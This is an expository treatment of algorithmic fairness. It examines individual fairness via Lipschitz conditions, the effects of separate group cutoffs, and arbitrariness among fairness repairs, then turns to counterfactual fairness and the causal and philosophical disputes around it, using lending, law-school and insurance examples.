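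| Cutoffs of 7 and 5 | 250 | 775 | 9,300 |

The 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs, and the common cutoff already violated the condition for more than a third of them. Most of the violations therefore come from using any hard cutoff. But only the repair gave opposite decisions to people at distance 0.

Under equalized odds, which requires randomizing some decisions, applicants with the same score are still treated differently depending on their group. The equalized-odds rule for these applicants keeps the cutoff of 5 for group 1 and gives everyone in group 0 who scores from 3 to 7 a 31% chance of a loan. Applicants in group 1 are certain of a loan at scores of 5, 6 and 7 and have no chance at 3 and 4. The difference between the groups at each score is smaller than before, but it affects five scores instead of two.

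The model can give different scores to equally creditworthy people, and a rule that uses only score and group cannot detect this. Suppose that two applicants in group 0 have the same income, debts and repayment habits, and any loan officer would call them equally creditworthy. One of them recently moved from abroad and has a short credit file, so the model gives that person a 4 and the other an 8. The score metric puts them 4/9 apart, but a better metric would put them at distance 0. The rule can give them the same chance only by giving the same chance to everyone in group 0 who scores 4 or 8, including the people whose scores are right. Moving the cutoff below 4 would treat these two alike, but the same problem could arise for a pair on either side of the new cutoff. Finding such pairs takes information from the application files that the scores don't contain.

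### Why the closure theorem does not apply

The theorem of Dwork and colleagues that post-processing preserves the Lipschitz condition seems to contradict all of this, but it covers only a single function applied to everyone's outcome. Let M be a rule that satisfies the condition, and let f(o) be the chance that a later step accepts a person who received outcome o. The overall chances of x and y then differ by

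Σₒ [M(x)(o) − M(y)(o)] f(o)

Each f(o) lies between 0 and 1, so this sum can't exceed the total variation distance between M(x) and M(y), which is at most d(x, y).

Now let the later step use f₀ for group 0 and f₁ for group 1. If x is in group 0 and y in group 1, their chances differ by

Σₒ [M(x)(o) − M(y)(o)] f₀(o) + Σₒ M(y)(o) [f₀(o) − f₁(o)]

The first sum stays within the old limit. The second depends on how far apart the two functions are, which the metric does not limit. If x and y are at distance 0, the first sum is 0 and the second equals the gap.

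Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, found the same boundary for an approximate form of equalized odds. If a risk score meets the criterion, the decisions of a judge who acts only on that score also meet it, but those of a judge who also considers the defendant's race may not. They also proved that, unless the groups have nearly equal rates of the outcome or the available features predict it perfectly, some decision makers using a score that meets the criterion will do better by taking group into account.

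A second mismatch would keep the theorem from applying even with a common cutoff. A good model may give similar people similar scores, but the Lipschitz condition is stricter because it compares probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose the score counts as the outcome, and a model always gives one person a 6 and a similar person a 7. Their distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The model's output therefore violates the condition before any cutoff is applied, and there is no guarantee for post-processing to preserve. A hard cutoff between the two scores then gives these two people opposite decisions.

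Adding noise can remove the abrupt jump in acceptance at a cutoff, but not the gap that separate cutoffs create between groups. Suppose the lender adds to each score a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 9. The distributions of two people's noisy scores now differ by exactly |r − r′|/9, so the noisy score satisfies the condition, and so does any common cutoff on it. A cutoff of 10 accepts each applicant with probability (r − 1)/9, the familiar Lipschitz rule that accepts half of group 0 and about a third of group 1. To accept half of group 1 as well, the lender would have to lower that group's cutoff to about 8.5. At every score up to 8, applicants in group 1 would then have a chance of acceptance about 16 percentage points higher than applicants in group 0 with the same score.

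### The data do not determine the metric

However much data a lender has on scores, groups and outcomes, it can't ensure that its cutoffs satisfy the similarity condition without an assumption about who is similar. For any rule that gives two people, x and y, different chances of a loan, there is a metric under which the rule violates the condition. This metric puts x and y at distance 0 and every other pair at distance 1. It is consistent, since no distance exceeds the sum of two others that connect the same people. The data would be the same whether or not this metric were the right one, so they can't rule it out.

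The only rule that satisfies the similarity condition under every metric is therefore one that gives every applicant the same chance of approval. No lender would want such a rule, because it ignores the applications.

Requiring a rule to be safe under every metric is very restrictive, and a lender with partial knowledge of the metric can sometimes do better. If a regulator established that the distance between any two applicants is at least the difference in their scores divided by 9, the lender could safely accept an applicant with score r with probability (r − 1)/9. But the regulator's finding would be new information about similarity.

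We could instead derive the metric from the data by defining the distance between two people as the difference in their chances of repaying. Someone would have to defend that choice, and it strengthens the case against separate cutoffs. Among the two hundred applicants, people with equal scores are equally likely to repay, so the distance between them is 0 and premise 3 holds at every score.

A lender that accepts the score metric must treat people with equal scores equally, so it has to use the same rule for both groups. To see whether such a group-blind rule can achieve demographic parity, let p(k) be the chance of acceptance at score k, and let S₀(k) and S₁(k) be the shares of each group that score k or higher.

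| Score k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀(k) | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| S₁(k) | 85% | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Everyone gets at least p(1), and each person who reaches score k gains the step from p(k − 1) to p(k). The difference between the groups' acceptance rates is therefore

Σₖ [p(k) − p(k − 1)] × [S₀(k) − S₁(k)], for k from 2 to 10

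Group 0 has the larger share at every k, so the second factor is always positive. If a higher score never lowers a person's chance, the first factor is never negative. The terms can then add up to zero only if the first factor is zero at every k, so everyone has the same chance. The result also holds for equal opportunity, because among people who would repay, group 0 also has the larger share at or above every score.

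This result depends on the requirement that a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance of a loan. Without it, a lender could satisfy both demographic parity and the Lipschitz condition by giving the ten people in each group who score 6 a 1/9 chance of a loan and everyone else none, which would favor a score of 6 over a score of 10. In other populations, the same share of each group may happen to meet a common cutoff, which would then achieve parity.

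### Measuring similarity by rank

The main objection to this argument is that scores are a poor way to compare people from different groups. If members of group 1 have faced worse schools or lower wages, an applicant in the top third of group 1 may resemble an applicant in the top third of group 0, even if their scores differ. On this view, the distance between two people is the difference in their percentile ranks within their own groups. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, call this relative similarity and contrast it with absolute similarity, which depends on a person's position in the whole population.

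The rank metric does remove the gap. Cutoffs of 7 and 5 accept the top 40% of each group, so two people with the same rank get the same decision. An applicant from group 0 who scores 6 can no longer object that an applicant from group 1 with the same score was accepted, because the latter ranks higher in their own group.

Comparing people by rank still leaves similar people with opposite decisions at the cutoff. If everyone with a given score takes the rank at the middle of that score's range, people in group 0 who score 7 are 35% of the way down from the top, and people who score 6 are 45% of the way down. These two sets of people are 0.10 apart and get opposite decisions. In group 1, the people on either side of the cutoff are 0.15 apart. Finer scores would bring the nearest pairs across the cutoff closer together, but their decisions would still be opposite. Ranks also don't correct errors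 in the scores, since a person whose score is wrong also has the wrong rank.

The objection is also much stronger for demographic parity than for the error-rate criteria. Equal opportunity may require the lender to accept different shares of the two groups, and then people of the same rank can get different decisions. Equalized odds weakens the objection further. Someone 35% from the top of group 0 has a score of 7 and a 31% chance of a loan, while someone at the same rank in group 1 is certain to get one. Measuring similarity by rank within each group was meant to remove this gap, but it doesn't do so here.

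Another metric adds two points to every score in group 1 before comparing people, which turns cutoffs of 7 and 5 into a single cutoff of 7. A lender might have good reason to make this adjustment if the model underrated group 1 by two points, but in this example equal scores mean equal chances of repaying. The adjustment also fits only these applicants. If next year's applicants required cutoffs of 7 and 4 for parity, adding two points would leave the cutoffs one point apart.

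Separate cutoffs therefore satisfy the similarity condition under both metrics only because each metric adds a judgment about who counts as similar across groups. That judgment does not come from the cutoffs. It may well be right, and there are moral reasons for and against it.

### When parity and individual limits are compatible

Xu and Strohmer worked out how far the two aims conflict when a rule adjusts a number, such as a predicted grade average, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. They looked for the adjustment that gives every group the same distribution of predictions with the smallest total squared change. In their example, a college admits equal numbers of men and women, and the best adjustment gives the man and the woman at each percentile the average of their two predictions.

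The first test of this solution is a Lipschitz limit, under which two people's adjusted predictions may differ by at most K times the difference between their original ones, whatever their groups. Unless parity already held, the best adjustment fails for every K, and so does every partial version that moves predictions only some of the way. The proof assumes that the rule can handle every possible prediction from every group. The rule must then change some prediction differently for men and women. A man and a woman who both start with that prediction end up with different ones, which no K allows because their original difference was zero.

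Adding random noise to the adjustment does not remove the violation. If the lender or college adds noise that averages zero, the two people's expected results still differ. If the noise has the same distribution in both groups, the distributions of their results differ too. This argument applies only to noise added around the best adjustment. A pure lottery would satisfy both requirements, but Xu and Strohmer set such rules aside because they are useless for prediction.

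A looser standard gives a positive result. It says that whenever two original predictions are less than ε apart, the adjusted ones must be less than about δ apart. Two people with the same original prediction may now get different results, up to that limit. Let L be the largest change the adjustment makes to anyone's prediction. The best adjustment meets the looser standard if

L ≤ (δ − ε)/2

The bound holds because two people start at most ε apart and each moves by at most L, so they end at most ε + 2L apart, which is no more than δ. Xu and Strohmer also show that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about how the predictions are distributed.

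Suppose that scores were continuous, with the same bell-shaped spread in two groups of equal size, and means of 5.5 and 4.07 as in the running example. The best adjustment lowers everyone in group 0 by 0.715 points and raises everyone in group 1 by the same amount. If ε is half a point, full parity is compatible with the standard only if δ is at least 1.93 points. If a regulator allowed a δ of only 1.2 points, Xu and Strohmer's theorem for partial repairs would guarantee compatibility if the college or lender made 49% of the full adjustment to each score, which would leave 51% of the original difference between the groups.

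This calculation requires only the predictions and groups, so an organization can do it before changing anything. If the original model meets the standard for some δ, the adjusted model meets it for δ + 2L, which limits the harm. This limit means little for yes-or-no decisions, because changing even one refusal to an acceptance makes L equal to 1, and two decisions can never differ by more than 1 anyway. The looser standard also measures similarity by the original predictions, so it does not protect pairs that the original model wrongly separated.

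### How much depends on the choice of repair

Group criteria do not determine which individuals benefit. Among the two hundred applicants, three pairs of cutoffs achieve exact parity: 10 and 8 accept 10 people from each group, 7 and 5 accept 40, and 4 and 3 accept 70. The lender can distinguish these rules by profit, but in practice several repairs may perform equally well on every measure the lender checks. If those repairs accept different people, some applicants' outcomes depend on a choice that nobody justified. This arbitrariness does not by itself violate the Lipschitz condition.

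Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how much different fairness repairs overlap in whose decisions they change. On five standard datasets, they trained a neural network for accuracy alone and then applied five repairs for demographic parity and three for equalized odds, including separate cutoffs. Where possible, they tuned the repairs to similar accuracy and fairness. For each repair, they listed the people whose decision differed from the original model's. In all five datasets, less than 9% of the people who appeared on any list appeared on every list. For the parity repairs on credit data, the figure was below 2%. Comparing several methods at once makes a low overlap more likely, since a single unusual method can shrink it. Even so, for most of the affected people, whether their decision changed depended on which method was used.

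The repairs also differed in how they reached parity. On census income data, one gave the favorable prediction to about 17% of both men and women, and another to about 9%.

Krco and colleagues then ran each repair ten times. The table compares separate cutoffs with a method that builds the parity constraint into training.

| Dataset | Separate cutoffs: average share of people changed | Separate cutoffs: changed in all ten runs | Constraint in training: average share changed | Constraint in training: changed in all ten runs |
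|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.57% | 8.49% | 18.89% | 0.06% |
| Bank | 3.79% | 2.72% | 9.37% | 0.16% |
| COMPAS | 15.98% | 13.52% | 31.12% | 29.70% |
| Credit | 1.03% | 0.64% | 18.41% | 0.03% |
| Dutch | 18.20% | 17.32% | 27.35% | 0.01% |

Separate cutoffs compare well with the training method here. They changed fewer decisions on every dataset, and mostly changed decisions about the same people each time. On four of the five datasets, the training method changed decisions consistently for almost nobody.

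In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of chance by training ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, and then repairing each one. On records of American high school students, the original models mostly agreed. After the repair, predictions were consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

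On a sample of 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, repairs did very well by the usual measures, cutting the average difference in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the repairs made the scores of half the people much less consistent from one random seed to the next. A third repair produced models that agreed on 90% of people, so the instability depends on the method.

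Adding a fairness constraint can leave more room for disagreement between equally accurate models. Long and colleagues explain this with a rule that has a single cutoff for everybody. Without the constraint, one cutoff is the most accurate. If that cutoff breaks the constraint, the best permitted cutoffs may be one above it and one below it, equally accurate and equally fair. The decision for people who score between the two then depends on which one the designer picks. In the worst case, the disagreement can affect everyone. Twenty models that are each 95% accurate in both groups could make their mistakes on entirely different people, so that every person gets a wrong decision from one of them.

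With separate cutoffs, a person's decision can also change with how strictly the lender enforces parity. In *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, Nachum and Jiang (2019) constructed a case in which the decision changes twice as the lender tolerates a larger difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Under exact parity, the most accurate cutoff for both groups is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lender refuses a member of the first group who scores 0.2. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, that group's most accurate cutoff drops to 0.15 and the person gets a loan. With a tolerance of 40 points, it rises to 0.65 or higher and the lender refuses the person again.

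The score in that example is badly flawed, since some people with high scores never repay. Nachum and Jiang proved that the reversals cannot happen if the score is the best possible one and the lender may randomize. Real scores fall short of that, and the reversals also appeared when Nachum and Jiang set separate cutoffs on real data. They add that a lottery looks capricious if each applicant gets one draw, and that applicants can exploit it if they may apply again.

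More recent work treats arbitrariness as a separate property to measure and control. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that group fairness measures vary substantially between training runs, and that conclusions drawn from them can mislead when one looks at individuals. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) recommend deliberately searching for the fairest of the equally accurate models and identifying who is most exposed to arbitrary decisions.

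The usual remedy is to average several models. Long and colleagues proved that the chance of a substantial disagreement between two such averages falls exponentially with the number of models in each. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 repaired models were as consistent as the original models, and on the American student data, averages of 17 were enough. Error rates stayed nearly equal across groups, though the proof does not guarantee this. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) takes these results as a sign that fairer models need not be more arbitrary. Averaging makes decisions repeatable, but it does not ensure that similar people are treated similarly. If the lender applied cutoffs of 7 and 5 to a perfectly stable score, it would still refuse the same 20 people in group 0 and accept the same 25 people in group 1 every time.

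## Counterfactual fairness: the same decision in another group

Fairness through awareness compares each applicant with other applicants, which requires a similarity metric. Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the same person as they would have been in another group. This requires a causal model instead, because group membership may have affected the applicant's schooling, income and credit record long before they applied. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion and a way to build predictors that meet it.

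### Savings in another group

Kusner and colleagues use the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model contains observable variables, such as an applicant's group and savings, and background variables, which affect the observable ones but have no causes inside the model. Each observable variable has a structural equation that determines its value from its causes.

Suppose that employers pay members of group 1 less, which leaves each of them with $2,000 less in savings than they would otherwise have. In thousands of dollars, an applicant's savings X are then

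X = U − 2A

The background variable U stands for everything else that affects savings, such as thrift, family help and luck. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. If a charity brought everyone's savings to exactly $10,000, the equation for savings would become X = 10, and savings would no longer depend on group or thrift. Nobody's group or thrift would change, because an intervention affects only what comes after it in the causal order.

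A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose a lender requires savings of $6,000 and refuses an applicant in group 1 who has $5,000. Finding out what the lender would have decided had this person belonged to group 0 takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background variables from the observed facts. Since 5 = U − 2, U is 7.
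2. Set the protected attribute to its other value, so A is 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute, keeping the same background variables. Savings are now 7, or $7,000, and the lender accepts.

The lender never looked at the applicant's group, yet the same person would have received the loan in group 0.

Observed facts seldom reveal the background variables exactly. If savings depended separately on thrift and on gifts from parents, many combinations would produce $5,000. The first step then gives a probability distribution over the background variables, and the last gives a distribution over decisions. The definition therefore compares distributions. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

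Pr(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. Here Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the decision that results from setting A to a′ and recomputing. The conditions after the vertical bar are the same on both sides, because both sides describe one person and use the same evidence about that person's background variables.

### The red car

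Kusner and colleagues use an insurance example to explain why deleting the protected attribute is not enough. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see race and the car's color but not aggressiveness. If it deletes race and predicts accidents from color, it charges members of that group more for a color preference unrelated to their driving.

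Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = 2A + U, where A is the driver's group (0 or 1) and U is aggressiveness. Half of all drivers belong to each group, U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a driver's yearly claims differ from the average by U hundred dollars. An ordinary regression of claims on X alone predicts a difference of 0.5 × (X − 1) hundred dollars. Moving a driver from group 0 to group 1 raises X by 2 and the predicted claims by $100, although the driver is as safe as before. If the insurer includes race in the regression, the prediction becomes X − 2A, which equals U. Moving the driver to group 1 now raises both X and 2A by 2, so the prediction stays the same.

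So this insurer has to use race to be fair. Kusner and colleagues show that any prediction that varies with X and ignores race fails here, because changing race always changes X. But including race in a regression doesn't always work. In their second example, a city predicts arrests to allocate police. Segregated housing means that race affects where people live, and neighborhoods with more police record more arrests. Since the neighborhood itself affects the outcome, a regression on neighborhood and race reproduces the effect of race on arrests.

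A lemma in the same paper gives a safer method, which is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. Any such predictor is counterfactually fair, because changing the attribute does not change the background variables or the equations for the variables it uses, so its output keeps the same distribution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. X − 2A is counterfactually fair even though it uses the driver's color preference, which race affects, because the effect cancels out. The definition also does not require accuracy. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a coin flip satisfies it.

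The lemma permits some inputs that may seem objectionable. For example, a predictor could use the race of a person's mother, because it affects the person's race and not the other way around. Kusner and colleagues would normally add the mother's race to the protected attributes. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, later stressed that the definition does not require this, since someone has to choose the protected attributes before applying it.

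In many problems, race or sex affects nearly every recorded feature, so few features meet the lemma's condition. Kusner and colleagues therefore train the predictor on inferred background variables. For each person, their algorithm draws many plausible values of these variables, given the person's features and group, and fits the predictor to the draws. For a new applicant, it makes similar draws and averages the predictions.

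### Comparisons that test something else

Counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute and holds constant only what does not depend on it, so the refused applicant's savings rise to $7,000 in the counterfactual. Many descriptions say instead that everything else about the person is held constant. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it this way, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) attributes the same assumption to the definition. A test that changed the group label but left the savings at $5,000 would detect nothing wrong, and it would pass any rule that ignores the label, including the insurer's rule based on color alone. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of a 27-year-old loan applicant with a 60% chance of acceptance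 to show that changing only the recorded gender disregards the connections between gender and the rest of the file.

Comparing two real people with the same features can also make a counterfactually fair rule look unfair. If two applicants each have $5,000, the one in group 0 has a U of 5 and the one in group 1 has a U of 7. A lender that decides based on U may accept only the second, even though each would have received the same decision in the other group. Kusner and colleagues note that a study matching people on their features would therefore find an effect of group in a counterfactually fair rule.

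*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) combines the two kinds of comparison. For a person who complains of discrimination, it compares the decision maker's treatment of real people who resemble the complainant with its treatment of real people who resemble the complainant's counterfactual profile. This test and counterfactual fairness can give different results. A lender may reject both the complainant and the counterfactual version, which satisfies counterfactual fairness, even though the counterfactual profile is closer to the cutoff and people who resemble it get loans more often.

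A rule can also pass a causal test on average but fail it for individuals. Kusner and colleagues warn that even if changing everyone's group would leave the overall acceptance rate the same, the rule might still discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half.

Fairness through awareness comes closest to counterfactual fairness when its similarity metric depends on the background variables. Such a metric would put an applicant in group 0 with $7,000 and one in group 1 with $5,000 at distance 0, because both have a U of 7. The two requirements still differ. A hard cutoff at a U of 6 gives each person the same decision in either group, but it treats people at 5.9 and 6.1 differently, which the Lipschitz condition forbids if the metric puts them close together. Conversely, a lender could satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a metric based on savings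 by letting the chance of a loan rise gently with savings, but applicants in group 1 would still have had a better chance in group 0.

### Predicting grades in law school

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from an entrance exam score and earlier college grades, with race and sex as the protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affect all of these scores, so no observed feature was safe to use under the lemma. To get around this, they built two causal models.

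The first model assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, and that knowledge, race and sex produce college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge from the data and predicted first-year grades from that estimate alone. The second model makes the stronger assumption that race and sex add a fixed amount to each score. The researchers subtracted these amounts from the exam score and the college grades and used what remained as the inputs.

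They compared both predictors with one that used every feature and one that left out race and sex. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on students who were not in the training data.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error | Increase over the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | Exam, college grades | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |
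| Fair, additive | What remains of exam and grades | 0.918 | 5.2% |

The fair predictors had about 3% to 4% more error than a predictor that left out race and sex. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because both causal models assume that race and sex also affect first-year grades, and a predictor that matched those grades as closely as possible would reproduce that effect.

To check fairness, the researchers assumed the hidden-knowledge model was true. They used it to generate students' scores, first with their actual race or sex and then with a different one, and compared the resulting predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, somewhat less, the unaware model's. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on exam scores and college grades in the hidden-knowledge model.

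The errors in the table come from real students, while the fairness results come from simulated ones. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and say the experiment was meant to measure performance when the assumptions hold. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than the gain in fairness, since nobody can observe the grades a student would have earned as a member of another race.

### What it means to have been of another race

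Some critics doubt that this last phrase describes anything definite. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that law and social science are wrong to define discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to causal models in machine learning.

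Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge modularity, the assumption that one can alter one causal link in a model and leave the others as they are. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of university department implies that sex is a trait that exists apart from such choices and causes them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, Sunday Mass is arguably part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. In the same way, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, so intervening on that association changes the category whose effects one wanted to measure.

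They add that discrimination is a special kind of wrong only because the category has this social meaning. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind. But people with attached earlobes do not face a wider pattern of disadvantage, so the rejection lacks what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power created them, it is hard to change one person's race separately from that history. The idea of simply switching a person's race best fits the theory that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also see no objective way to decide which imagined world is most similar to the actual one.

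Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They also point to experiments that put different names on job applications, which they interpret as changing how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that this only shifts the problem from race to the perception of race, because people do not agree on what they are perceiving.

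Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the job experiments more carefully. The researchers change a name, which employers treat as a signal of race, so the result is evidence about racial discrimination. This works even if race is a social construction. Weinberger contrasts it with asking whether a rejected candidate would have been hired if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that life, she might never have applied.

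Weinberger's defense is convincing for the experiments, but it does not fully support counterfactual fairness. Changing a name leaves the candidate's qualifications alone, whereas the law-school model has to estimate what a student's exam score would have been in another group. The savings example is easier to defend because setting A to 0 there means specifically that employers paid this person at group 0's rate. The objection is strongest when a model combines a lifetime of influences into one arrow, and weaker when each arrow represents a process that somebody could describe and change.

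*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews the suggestion that researchers study factors people can change, such as education, and the pathways through which racial classification operates. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes imagining the removal of unjust social processes instead of a change of race, though it recognizes that segregation is also hard to imagine away without altering much of society. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) calls for models to include people's environments, which no individual's features can capture. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) questions whether an effect of race has to be defined with all else held equal, if race includes the social attributes that go with belonging to a racial group.

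### Which effects count as unfair

The original definition treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, which gives a strange result for graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it disappeared within departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex and admission share no hidden causes, the original definition would require equal overall admission rates, whatever departments people applied to.

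Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-specific version. If the choice of department is the applicant's own and therefore acceptable, the university may use it, and the counterfactual changes the applicant's sex but keeps their actual department. Sex must not affect admission through any of the remaining paths.

*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) explains how to separate the paths. Suppose the lender scores applicants by their savings in thousands of dollars and subtracts one point from members of group 1. The applicant in group 1 with $5,000 scores 4. Changing the group along only the direct path removes the penalty but keeps savings at $5,000, which gives a score of 5. Changing it along only the path through savings raises savings to $7,000 but keeps the penalty, which gives 6. Changing both gives 7. If the lender considered the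 effect of wages on savings acceptable, it would have to remove only the one-point penalty.

Someone must decide which paths are acceptable, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes this as a choice for institutions. A lender could then excuse whichever paths are costly to correct. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would also dispute the Berkeley judgment, because the forces that steer women away from mathematics are part of what they object to.

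People who agree that an effect is unfair may still disagree about how a fair prediction should treat it. In 2022, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagined a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study, but who earns the same grades as an applicant without a disability. They feared that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional person as average. Silva replies that it need not, because the disabled applicant would have earned at least the same grades without the disability, and the other applicant at most the same grades with it. A predictor whose score rises with both actual and counterfactual grades therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

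Silva takes more seriously a different worry, that the loan could leave the applicant in debt. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced has a higher risk of default, and a fair prediction does not make the customers less prejudiced. Silva argues that institutions should share the risk, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for lenders, instead of refusing everyone whom others treat unfairly. This seems right, but it implies that a fair prediction may not benefit the applicant unless somebody also pays for the consequences.

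### Whether anyone can know the causal model

Every calculation so far assumes the equations are correct. Kusner and colleagues accept that even data from ideal experiments cannot confirm them, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They recommend treating any model as provisional.

Silva shows that a small change to the model can change the answer. The equation X = U − 2A assumes that a person would have the same U in either group. Suppose instead that each person has two separate background values with the same distribution, one for each group, and that only the value for their actual group affects their savings. Both models predict the same distribution of savings in each group. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not distinguish the models, because it would show each person's savings in only one group. But the refused applicant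 would have had exactly $7,000 in group 0 under the first model, and could have had any amount found in group 0 under the second.

Researchers usually settle the matter with an assumption. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that each variable has a single background number and always rises with it, in every group. A person then keeps the same percentile rank when their group changes, so someone at the 30th percentile of savings in group 1 would be at the 30th percentile in group 0. This is weaker than assuming that group membership lowers a variable by the same amount for everyone, but it rules out Silva's second model by assumption alone.

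Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to repeated decisions. Their work was motivated by a program that chose each week whether patients at risk of opioid misuse would get a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counselor. Some evidence suggests that Hispanic patients report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, so a program that used these reports without adjustment might give them fewer counselor calls. Their version of counterfactual fairness requires that, at every step, the chances of each type of call would be the same if the patient had belonged to another group, with past calls held constant.

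Others report how far the answer could vary, either by checking many possible causal graphs, as Valério et al. (2026) do in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, or by computing bounds within one graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes such bounds for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For one subgroup of defendants under 30, it estimates how much the score would have changed had they been over 30, and the top of the range is more than twelve times the bottom. It also reports that race has exactly zero effect and concludes that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but this result follows from its causal graph, which has no path from race to the score. A graph with arrows from race to prior charges and from prior charges to the score would allow a nonzero effect.

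## Why separate cutoffs cannot guarantee counterfactual fairness

A lender can set separate cutoffs knowing only how scores, groups and outcomes are distributed. But whether the resulting rule is counterfactually fair depends on what produced that distribution, and different causes can produce the same distribution. Hardt and colleagues used two such causal stories to show the limits of their own criteria.

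### Two stories behind the same data

Both stories have two groups of equal size. The equations are simpler if the group A and the outcome Y take the values −1 and 1, where Y = 1 means the person repays.

In the home-language story, group membership affects the chance of repaying:

Pr(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a))

About 88% of group 1 repay, compared with 12% of group −1. The lender sees two features. X₁ is something like the language an applicant speaks at home, and it always equals A. X₂ is something like a record of financial activity, which depends on group only through repayment:

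X₂ = Y + noise

The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The most accurate score adds the two features, R* = X₁ + X₂, so it profiles people by home language. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂, which depends only on applicants' finances.

In the wealth story, the lender sees a single feature X₃, such as wealth, which differs between the groups and determines the chance of repaying:

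Pr(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x))

In group a, wealth has mean a + 1 for a share 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) of people and mean a − 1 for the rest, with variance 1 in both cases. The most accurate score is R* = X₃, which does not use group membership. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use X₃ − A, which subtracts 1 from the score of everyone in group 1 and adds 1 to the score of everyone in group −1. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

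The outcome, the group, the original score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both stories. In the home-language story, R* equals A + Y + noise, so within group a it varies around a + 1 for people who repay and around a − 1 for people who default, exactly as wealth does in the other story. By Bayes' rule, a person with an R* of r then has a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group, which matches the equation for wealth. The corrected score is R* − A in both stories.

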